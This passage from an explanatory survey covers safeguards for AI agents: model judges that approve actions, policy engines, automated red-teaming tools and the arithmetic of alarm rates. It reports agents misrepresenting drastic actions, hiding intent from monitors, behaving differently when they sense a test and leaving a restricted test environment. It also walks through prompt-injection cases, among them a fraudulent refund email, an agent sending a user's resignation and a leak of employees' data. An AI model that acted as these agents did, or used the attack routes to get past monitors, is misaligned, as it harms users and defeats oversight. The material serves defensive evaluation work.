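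Anthropic has since strengthened the judge. Apollo Research ran the attacks mentioned in the first section against both versions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Most of the improvement came from extra facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The harness supplies these facts, so the judge gets more context without relying on the agent's account. Anthropic's article does not update the 17% figure for real overreach.

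### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent can work freely inside it and needs approval only to cross the boundary, for example to reach a blocked website or change a file outside the permitted folders. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced the person who approves such requests with a second Codex agent.

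In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions from its internal use, the sandbox handled 9,280 and the judge received the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the agent would have stopped 720 times. OpenAI estimates that stops fell about 200-fold overall.

The sandbox accounts for most of this, but the judge never reviews what the agent does inside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary rather than make the judge more lenient.

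OpenAI's judge receives much more than Anthropic's: the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. This access lets it establish where a job number came from, which Anthropic's judge cannot do, but also exposes it to hostile text in tool results and to the agent's justifications. Nobody has published a test that varies only how much the judge can see across the two products, so it is hard to say which company is right.

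Trębacz and colleagues report three tests of harmful actions:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overreach, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections: running outside code, leaking secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering added | 90.2% |
| Harmful trajectories from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

OpenAI says most of the drop from 99.3% to 90.2% came from cases that were not serious enough to deny, and that its researchers often agreed with the judge. Outsiders can't check this without the cases. In the last row, a trajectory counts as caught if the judge would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than rejecting the harmful one. OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's 52 were real, so the 9.7% miss rate of OpenAI's judge on overreaching actions does not show that it is better than Anthropic's.

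The judge also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. This suggests a false-positive rate below 1%, if the users were right. But people approve nearly everything, so some of the judge's denials may have been correct and some of its approvals may have been wrong.

Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews of the same turn. A user can override a denial to let the agent retry that action once. The judge also reviews the retry and may deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

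Trębacz and colleagues warn that human and automated red-teamers misled the judge into approving commands. They also say the judge does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI has changed the judge since these tests. Vaughan (2026), in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*, reports that an update on 5 August 2026 gave it safer defaults for models with strong hacking abilities.

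Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products in July 2026, making ten attempts at each of 72 prompt injections. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Even without a judge, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows almost nothing about what auto mode's judge contributes. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, so auto-review and the sandbox together stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

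### Letting a model find the facts and code decide

Both companies ask a model to decide whether an action should run. A designer can instead ask the model narrower questions and let code reach the verdict. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) turns each proposed call into a fixed set of records. Code fills in whatever it can compute, such as whether the tool is on the list for this task or whether an approval is still pending. A model fills in the records that require understanding text, and must choose from a fixed list of values. Code then combines the records and applies the policy.

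At the invented airline, the model might have to classify the source of the card number in a refund call as the booking, the passenger's message or an outside email. If it chooses the email, a rule denies the refund. Hostile text can still affect the model's choice, but it cannot add an option or change the rule.

Because every record has a limited number of values, a solver can check all the combinations before the policy goes live for any that the policy allows but a safety requirement forbids. As with Cedar, the proof does not show that the facts are correct, so if the model wrongly reports that a fraudster's card came from the booking, the code will approve the refund.

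Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow some outside instructions and ignore others. On AgentDyn, 3.6% to 11.1% of attacks succeeded without a defense, depending on the model, and at most 0.7% succeeded with ActGov. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo with ActGov. The effect on task completion varied by model. With Qwen3.6-flash, the agent completed 66.7% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks with or without ActGov, but with DeepSeek-v4-pro, completion fell from 76.7% to 60.0% when ActGov was added.

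These results depend on policies prepared for each benchmark. A model drafted them over ten rounds, using half of the benchmark's attacks as training material, and people reviewed them. When the AgentDojo policy was applied to AgentDyn, every attack failed, but the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks. When the AgentDyn policy was applied to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. ActGov refuses most work that its policy doesn't cover. An airline that added hotel bookings to its agents' duties would have to build a new policy first, or its agents would turn most hotel customers away.

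*Decision Gate*, a design from *Think Before You Act* (2026), divides the work in a similar way. Before the agent changes a record, code checks dates, amounts and other facts from the tool results, and a small model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for this cancellation. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the agent's proposed call fails the checks, the agent gets feedback and may revise the call.

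The researchers switched off parts of the gate on the fifty airline tasks in τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Configuration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |
| Model's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

Most of the gain came from ordinary code. The last two rows differ by four points, or two tasks, and the agent attempted each task only once in this comparison, so the difference could easily be chance. When six agents attempted each task three times, the number of tasks completed in all three runs rose for four agents and fell for two. Simply making gpt-oss-120b reconsider each change helped as much as the full gate.

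The study also found mistakes that a better judge would not catch with the same questions. Of the 260 proposed changes the researchers labelled, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those broke none of the rules the gate's questions checked. The questions covered the airline's policy, but these mistakes concerned what the customer wanted. For example, an agent might cancel the wrong one of a passenger's two bookings.

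### Verifiers that follow a whole procedure

A check on each action also misses earlier steps that the agent skipped. A telephone company may require its agents to identify the customer, diagnose the fault, suggest a remedy and confirm that it worked. An agent that skips the diagnosis breaks the procedure before it proposes any change to a record.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a company's policy into a flowchart. Each time the customer writes, a separate model compares the conversation with the chart, finds the first incomplete step and gives the agent that step to do next. Code stores the position in the chart, so the model doesn't have to track it. The model accepts facts about eligibility only if a tool result confirms them, but takes the customer's wishes from their messages.

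They compared it on τ²-bench with PolicyGuard, their own earlier judge, which checks only proposed changes. The agent and both judges ran on GPT-5.4. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts:

| Service | No judge | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

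The large gain is in telecom, where the policy consists mostly of ordered steps. The differences in retail could be chance. In the airline tasks, PolicyGuard was better at preventing forbidden changes. It handled all such cases correctly on every attempt, while PolicyGuide did so in 91.7% of them. PolicyGuide did better when a change was required, with 34.6% against 19.2%. Giving the agent the flowchart without the separate model did not help it complete more changes in any of the three services.

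Kang and colleagues also checked whether successful telecom agents had followed the procedure. Without a judge, 17.5% of attempts reached the right result by the right steps, and PolicyGuide raised this to 56.2%. In a test with customers who lied persuasively to get forbidden changes, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time without a judge, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

To address the same problem, Decision Gate checks for unfinished troubleshooting steps when the agent is about to give up. The share of tasks completed on all three runs rose for all eight agents tested on the telecom tasks, by an average of 16.9 points. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may have depended partly on the habits of one simulated customer.

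Both systems are better at correcting mistakes than at containing an attacker. PolicyGuide's guidance is advisory, Decision Gate limits how often it will send a call back, and a persistent agent could still make a forbidden change under either. They also differ greatly in cost. PolicyGuide's model costs about $0.40 per conversation, and Decision Gate's small model about $0.0017 per airline task. If the invented airline's million daily calls came from 200,000 conversations of five calls each, it would pay $80,000 a day for the first and $340 for the second. (The two estimates come from different models and different prices, but the gap is wide enough to survive that.)

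### Can one model guard another?

The main objection to all these designs is that the judge may fail in the same cases as the agent. Auto mode uses a Claude model to check Claude, and auto-review uses one Codex agent to check another. If both models treat a command that erases backups as harmless, the second check doesn't help. *Think Before You Act* cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which a small decision model and larger language models made overlapping errors as judges, so even a different type of model may not make independent errors.

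A model may also favor its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions both in a fresh conversation and in the conversation where the model had just taken them. Models were more lenient in the second case. One monitor was five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a prompt injection, and Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

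The same experiment supports the companies' designs, however. Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference by itself. The leniency came mostly from the shared conversation, and both auto mode and auto-review put the judge in a separate one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that some of the self-preference measured in other studies may be noise. A company that uses the same model twice should therefore worry less about favoritism than about gaps in the model's knowledge, which a fresh conversation does not fill. A judge from another developer might help, but the overlapping errors suggest it would help less than one would hope.

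Trębacz and colleagues argue that a judge also benefits from a narrower job. The agent's training rewards finishing the task, which pushes it to treat a permission boundary as one more obstacle. The judge isn't rewarded for finishing the task. It only has to decide about one action, and developers can test and improve it separately. This argument is persuasive for honest mistakes and overreach, where the pressure to finish causes the problem. It is weaker for deception, because a judge with a narrow job and a short transcript is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

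Defenders of model judges also compare them with human reviewers. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people blocked far fewer dangerous commands than the judge did. The result supports using a judge in place of an inattentive person, but Anthropic itself says that someone who reviews every action carefully may be worse off with auto mode. A tired reviewer may approve a bad refund one afternoon and refuse the same one the next morning, whereas a judge with a blind spot will probably approve it repeatedly. Anyone who discovers the blind spot can exploit it across a million calls a day. Attackers who study a judge and adapt to its verdicts can defeat it, so a judge should not be the only safeguard on actions the airline cannot undo.

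Another option is to monitor the agent's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act. An agent that plans to hide a transfer might reveal the plan there, even if each of its calls looks harmless. Anthropic's judge deliberately ignores this text, but Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary. An agent that conceals its reasoning can still trigger a rule about actions. Trębacz and colleagues also recommend monitoring the reasoning to catch agents that hide their aims from auto-review.

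Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only while that reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. An operator who upgrades to a more capable agent may therefore lose some of this protection, even if nothing else changes. Operators should repeat their tests of the monitor with every new model.

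## Building an automated red team for agents

Testing every new model requires a steady supply of attacks, and people write them slowly. An automated red team generates them in a loop. An attacker model proposes an attack, the agent encounters it while working in a copy of its normal environment, software scores the outcome, and the attacker uses the score to improve its next attempt. Much of the difficulty is in building the environment and the scoring, because the attacker will exploit flaws in the test as readily as flaws in the agent.

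### One unauthorized refund

Suppose the invented airline wants to know whether a stranger's email can make its agents pay out money that the airline doesn't owe. The loop might run like this:

1. The airline states the forbidden outcome as something code can check. Here, it is a refund to a card that did not pay for the ticket.
2. Engineers build a test copy of the service, with a few hundred made-up bookings, an inbox of ordinary mail, and a refund tool that records payments without making them.
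3. They give the agent a routine task, such as answering a complaint about lost luggage, and decide what the attacker may change. A fraudster can send an email but cannot edit the booking database, so the attacker model controls the text of one email and nothing else.
4. The attacker model receives the goal and a description of the service, and writes an email.
5. The agent carries out its task and reads the email along the way.
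6. Code compares the payment records before and after the run. It also checks whether the passenger with the lost luggage got a reply.
7. The attacker model receives the score and the agent's trajectory, and writes another email. The airline saves any success that differs from those it already has.

If the attacker could also rewrite the refund tool's responses, it would succeed constantly, but its attacks wouldn't reveal weaknesses that a real fraudster could exploit. The check on the luggage complaint matters because an agent could avoid every wrong refund by ignoring all its mail.

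The airline should run the loop both without its policy engine, to see how easily someone can mislead the agent, and with it, to see what gets past both. The engine already denies refunds to a different card, so with it running, the attacker would score zero on the outcome in step 1, and the airline might stop testing. But one of the emails could have led the agent to issue the fraudster a travel voucher, which the scoring code would have missed because no card payment took place. A better forbidden outcome would be the agent giving anything of value to someone the airline does not owe.

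### Where the attempts come from

The easiest way to get attack attempts is to use a fixed set. AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Sapien and FORGE, is one such set, and it uses code to check the final state of each environment. Because the attacks stay the same, a company can use it to compare two versions of an agent, but developers can also train on the same kinds of attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) notes that models quickly overfit to these attack patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. AgentDojo is designed for people to add new attacks, so it can also serve as the environment for the other methods.

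A company can instead ask a general-purpose model to write the attacks. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for a chatbot while a classifier picked out offensive replies. Today's models can attack agents the same way with little preparation, but they struggle with hard targets. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 ten scenarios in which it had to make a Codex agent leak data. It did about as well as a specially trained attacker on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones. Commercial models may also refuse to write attacks. For some experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests.

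An attacker does better when it can learn from its failures. Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of trial runs against an agent. In one, the attacker made independent attempts, and in the other it read the result of each attempt before writing the next. The second approach succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of runs. *AlphaPetri* describes a more elaborate search that scores each attempt for success and novelty and penalizes duplicates. Any such search needs a full run of the agent for each attempt, and it may only produce attacks similar to its initial ideas.

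Google's 2025 account of defending Gemini describes a suite of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against successive versions of the model. Wallace and colleagues group it with earlier work that either prompted an attacker model or trained one on narrow goals in a few environments. They work for a competitor, but their criticism points to a real weakness of small test suites, since an attacker trained only to steal data from an inbox may be poor at obtaining refunds.

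The most resource-intensive method is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make whatever led to success more likely. What the attacker learns on one target then carries over to the next.

| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Writing the attacks and renewing them | New attacks and attackers who adapt |
| Prompted attacker | Using the model | Targets that need many tries |
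| Search with feedback | Running the agent for every attempt | Attacks unlike its starting ideas |
| Trained attacker | Large-scale training in many environments | Situations unlike its training |

The airline has no reason to train its own attacker. It could start with a fixed set of attacks, which would expose the crudest failures for almost nothing. It could then run a search with feedback to find attacks that lead to the few outcomes most harmful to the airline.

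### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained against the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because an attack on an agent may succeed only after many steps, with no earlier sign of progress.

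In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that appeared in neither OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports. OpenAI gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that serious failures can happen but not how often. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

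GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a more general attacker trained by self-play, in which the attacker and the agents it attacks learn at the same time. Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or writing code. The attacker may alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it can test drafts on the defending agent before submitting a final version. Software rejects the attack if it breaks the rules of the scenario. Otherwise, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.

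Most of the environments came from tasks OpenAI already used to train its models. To turn a task into a red-teaming exercise, the researchers let the attacker edit a single email, web page or file that the agent would read. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

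The test closest to the airline's situation involved a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An agent from Andon Labs, which builds AI-run businesses as experiments, sets the machine's prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The system allowed prices as low as $0.50, so the price cut didn't break any rule about amounts.

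OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The trained model's failure rate varies widely between tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's message. When the attack arrived in a tool result, Wallace and colleagues report a failure rate below 4% on scenarios from a public competition. On attacks that they had selected for strength and kept out of training, the rate ranged from 11% to almost half, depending on the test set.

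Trajectory Labs succeeded in nearly one attempt in five on GPT-5.6 Sol when no judge or sandbox stood in the way. These tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but an operator should not plan around the 0.05%. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red cannot give an independent verdict on it. (On the other hand, the competition scenarios leave out the safeguards around the model, which a real attacker would also have to get past.)

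### Comparisons with human red teams

The best-known comparison between automated and human red-teamers comes from the same competition, in which human contestants tried to mislead agents through content the agents read. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios, removed the human attacks and had its models write new attacks against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

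Training explains only part of that gap. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the humans, and it improved substantially once it could practise on the target. Wallace and colleagues also caution that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The competition could not measure this because its organizers had already chosen the goals and where an attack could be placed. In the airline example, someone without a preset goal would first have to realize that vouchers can be spent like money.

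An automated attacker won't necessarily find attacks much earlier than outsiders do, either. Outside researchers independently discovered one of GPT-Red's most effective classes of attack at about the same time. GPT-Red has also had less training on conversations that span several messages, the kind most passengers have with an airline.

### Microsoft's tools for testing a company's own agent

Companies that want to test an agent without building an attacker can use Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, which was in public preview as of November 2025. According to the product's documentation (Microsoft, 2025), it uses more than 20 attack strategies from PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming software. The operator lists prohibited and high-risk actions or edits a list that the service drafts, and a person must confirm the list before the tests run. The service then generates attacks from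 the list and the descriptions of the agent's tools. It replaces real tools with mock versions that return synthetic data, and checks both the agent's replies and its tool calls for violations. A scorecard shows the attack success rate for each type of risk.

The confirmation step is worth the trouble because a generic list might flag every refund the airline's agents make as a "financial transaction" but omit changing the name on a ticket, which lets someone else use it to fly.

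Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a tool that lets the engineers building an agent write attacks as ordinary software tests that run whenever the code changes. A test can examine which tools the agent called and what changed as a result. Because an agent may resist an attack once and fall for it the next time, RAMPART can repeat a test and require, for instance, safe behavior in at least 80% of runs. That threshold would suit an agent that sometimes uses the wrong tone, but an agent that handles refunds could meet it while granting up to one in five fraudulent requests.

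Neither announcement reports how many failures the tools find. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, based on hands-on testing, concludes that PyRIT supports multi-turn conversations, scoring and logging well but is limited in tracking an agent's state and analyzing behavior over long tasks. The airline should therefore write its own tests for failures that build up over many calls, such as repeated refunds on one booking.

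### Petri and Bloom

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for this. A researcher writes a short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the results of the agent's tool calls, and a judge model scores the transcript for behavior such as deception or unrequested action. The airline could describe a passenger who has two bookings and writes "cancel my trip", to test whether the agent asks which one she means.

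For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 situations on every model tested, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts per model. GPT models rarely took drastic actions that nobody had requested. Grok 4 took such actions and then misrepresented them when questioned, more often than any other model. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many of the situations invite a given behavior. The airline could use the scores to choose between two models but not to estimate how many bookings an agent will wrongly cancel in a year.

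Petri covers many kinds of behavior thinly, while Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, examines one chosen behavior in much more depth. Anthropic has connected the two in Petri 3.0. A company could use Petri to discover that an agent sometimes conceals its mistakes, then use Bloom to investigate when. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. A developer that grades its own models with its own tool invites suspicion, and Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specializes in evaluations. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer in May.

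### Tests derived from a policy document

With all these tools, someone has to decide what to test. A company's policy document is an obvious source of tests, but writing them by hand is slow, and auditors struggle to trace a test back to the sentence it came from. Red Hat and ten partners, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM Research, have started an open-source project called asago to automate the process.

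In asago's planned design, one component extracts the risks from the policy and matches them to IBM's Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. Another works out which risks apply to a particular agent and what a test would need. The system then generates data and environments, runs them through existing red-teaming tools, and proposes fixes for whatever fails. If the airline's policy says refunds must go to the original card, asago should produce a scenario in which someone tries to divert a refund, and keep a record that links the result to the policy. The project is at an early stage. Developers can already try the component that maps policies to risks, but Red Hat has not reported how well the whole process works.

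A working demonstration, Red Hat's *Policy-Driven Agentic Red Teaming*, uses a similar process for a single risk. The software first classifies a risk by whether the agent should refuse the harmful action or a sandbox should block it, and tests only risks the agent should refuse. It classifies them by searching the description of the controls for words such as "network", so one incidental mention could exclude a risk from testing. A language model then invents a task, tools and data. In the demonstration, the agent's task is to summarize performance reviews for an engineering department.

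The agent first does the task with clean data while the red-teaming software records which files the agent opens. The software then plants hostile text only in those files and runs the task again. Without the clean run, the software might hide an attack in a file that the agent never opens, and the attack's failure would look like good security.

Both attacks worked. The agent emailed four employees' Social Security numbers and salaries to an outside address. Seven of eight security checks failed. The eighth, which looked for unexpected tools, passed because the agent had also used the email tool in the clean run.

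The agent passed all five usefulness checks during the attacks, so Red Hat says it completed its task perfectly. The checks compared the agent's steps with the clean run and confirmed that it produced a final answer, but none of them examined the summary. The demonstration used one small model and one scenario, so it shows that the method can find a failure but doesn't show how often agents fail.

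Tests drawn from a policy also share its omissions. If the airline's policy has no rule about the total refunded on a booking, a system that reads the policy has no basis for testing that total. The search in step 7 of the airline's loop is more likely to find the gap, as long as the scoring code counts all the money the airline pays out.

### Scoring errors and repeated successes

Red Hat's demonstration scores attacks by comparing the final state of the environment with the clean run. Code that does this is consistent, but it misses any harm its author did not define, as with the voucher. A model can read a whole transcript and detect unexpected harm or a misleading summary, but it makes mistakes. The airline could use code to score any run in which money or records changed, use a model to judge the content of messages, and have people read a sample of the results.

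If the grader records only a few successes, people should read them all, because a single scoring error can account for the entire reported rate. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the competition's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that the attack had failed.

Checking code can also be wrong, and a trained attacker will find its mistakes. In one of OpenAI's exercises, a defender had to follow an instruction not to use symbols or pictograms. An attacker got it to reply in Chinese, and the checking code counted the characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models often exploit such ambiguous cases. They use both code and model checks to catch other invalid wins, and give no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. In exercises about harmful requests, for example, they reject an attempt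 that already contains the forbidden information and only asks for a translation. Otherwise, the attacker would learn to exploit the test, and the defender would learn nothing useful.

An attacker may also find one attack that works and repeat it. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against a varied group of defenders, each resistant to different attacks, worked better. After training against nine models, an early version of GPT-Red found attacks that worked on one model but often failed on the others, which suggests that it was probing each model for its own weaknesses. Training the attacker while the defenders stayed fixed gave worse results, because the attacker became good mainly at beating the models it had trained on.

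The airline has one service to test, so it can't vary the defender as freely. But it can group successful attacks by cause before counting them. Five hundred emails that exploit the same missing rule are one finding, and a report of "500 successful attacks" would mostly measure how long the attacker ran. The airline could also tell the attacker which weaknesses are already known and stop rewarding attacks that exploit them.

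Comparisons between runs also need a stable environment. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor normally invents the data, the user's responses and even parts of the harness for each run. Two runs of the same scenario may therefore differ in ways that affect the agent's behavior. The airline's test copy avoids this if every run starts with the same bookings and inbox.

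### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may behave better because it has worked out that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this in a September 2025 study of models trained not to act covertly. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely and that its absence made them more likely. They could not rule out that some of the apparent improvement from training came from models recognizing the tests.

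Petri 2.0 has two features meant to make its tests harder to recognize. Anthropic rewrote the situations to add concrete background and remove giveaways, and it added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if one seems implausible. On Claude models, the two measures together reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the rewritten situations alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone. These reductions are relative, so a model that mentioned the test in 20 of 100 conversations would still do so in about 11 after a 47.3% reduction. The figures count only awareness that the model puts into words, and Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much unspoken awareness fell.

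Making the tests more realistic also made the results harder to interpret. Anthropic had moved the opportunities for misbehavior to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material, and some models overlooked them. Several models then scored lower on unrequested drastic action, which could be mistaken for an improvement in safety. An airline that hides a hostile email among two hundred ordinary ones should confirm that the agent opened it before counting the test as passed.

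Some signs that a scenario is a test come from its purpose, such as an agent's sudden access to secrets, and the researcher cannot remove them without also removing the temptation. The rest come from careless construction. A test copy of an airline's system, for example, might have passengers with names like "Test User 7", fares that are all round numbers, or a flight that isn't in any timetable.

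Anthropic has since proposed measuring realism directly. A judge model receives one transcript from a test and one from real use, and has to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the test about half the time. Anthropic finds this measure more reliable than counting how often an agent mentions a test, and reports that giving the auditor real system prompts and tools makes coding tests more realistic. Meridian Labs' *Dish*, an add-on for Petri, goes further by running the agent inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, so that it works with the same instructions and tool definitions as in everyday use. The airline could likewise test its agents in their production harness, connected to the test copy instead of the live service.

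### Isolating the test

A realistic test can do real damage if part of it turns out to be live, as when OpenAI's agents left a restricted test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Every red team therefore needs isolation, even one that expects its attacks to fail. The airline's test copy should run on separate machines with no route to the internet or the production network. Its payment keys should work nowhere else, its passengers should be invented, and neither the agent nor the attacker should be able to reach the scoring code. Before the first run, an engineer should try to contact an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The agent may infer from the missing internet connection that it is in a test, so the engineers would also have to imitate the websites it normally uses.

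The attacker also needs to be contained. GPT-Red can run commands in a terminal, and OpenAI keeps it separate from the models it releases so that criminals cannot use its skills. Even a smaller attacker produces a file of emails that successfully attack the airline's agents, and the airline should guard that file as carefully as its payment keys.

Some weaknesses appear only on the live system, because a simulation never matches it exactly. OpenAI tested a live vending machine, where the worst outcome was some cheap merchandise and a cancelled order. The airline could test its live agent on bookings that belong to its own staff, with refunds limited to a few dollars and an engineer ready to stop the agent.

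## Working out what the error rates mean at scale

Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for auto mode's judge. Whether a judge with those rates would be good enough for the invented airline depends on how many calls its agents make, how many of those are harmful and what happens after an alarm. Different assumptions about these can change the result several-fold.

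### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of the airline's million daily calls are harmful. A judge that misses 17% of them has a recall of 83%:

Harmful calls stopped: 100 × 0.83 = 83

Harmful calls missed: 100 × 0.17 = 17

Harmless calls stopped: 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

Share of alarms that are real: 83 ÷ (83 + 4,000) ≈ 2%

A harmful call is about 200 times as likely as a harmless one to set off an alarm, but harmless calls are 10,000 times as common, so most alarms would be false. The figure of 100 harmful calls a day is a guess, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. With 1,000 harmful calls a day, about 17% of alarms would be real, and with 10, only 0.2% would be.

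Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects computer intrusions. He assumed a small network with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting about ten entries. Even if the software detected every intrusion, only about 2% of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. For two-thirds to be real, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time.

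For half of the airline's alarms to be real, its judge could wrongly stop only about 1 in 12,000 harmless calls, a rate nearly fifty times lower than 0.4%. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 100 harmful calls would only raise the share of real alarms from 2.0% to 2.4%.

Tests rarely reveal this problem because they contain far more harm than real traffic, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out. On a test set where half the calls are harmful, 99.5% of the same judge's alarms would be real. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from several monitors were for safe trajectories. Those figures come from test data, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher in a live service.

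A false alarm does not always need a person's attention. In auto mode, the agent usually just has to retry once. So the airline could tolerate 4,000 false alarms a day much more easily if its agents found another way to finish most of those tasks than if a supervisor had to read every alarm.

The airline would also have trouble measuring how many harmful calls its judge misses. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen calls that the judge had allowed, they would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the day's 17 harmful ones. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) warns that block rates, and disagreements between two versions of a policy, are not error rates unless someone has established which verdicts were right. The airline can estimate recall by running known harmful calls through the judge in the test copy of its service, but the estimate will apply only to similar harm.

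### Rates per call and rates per trajectory

A rate of 0.4% per call sounds much better than Tether's false-positive rate of 4.7%, but Tether's figure is per trajectory. To convert one into the other, take the chance that every call in a harmless trajectory escapes a false alarm and subtract it from one:

Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − rate per call)^(number of calls)

For 25 calls: 1 − 0.996^25 ≈ 9.5%

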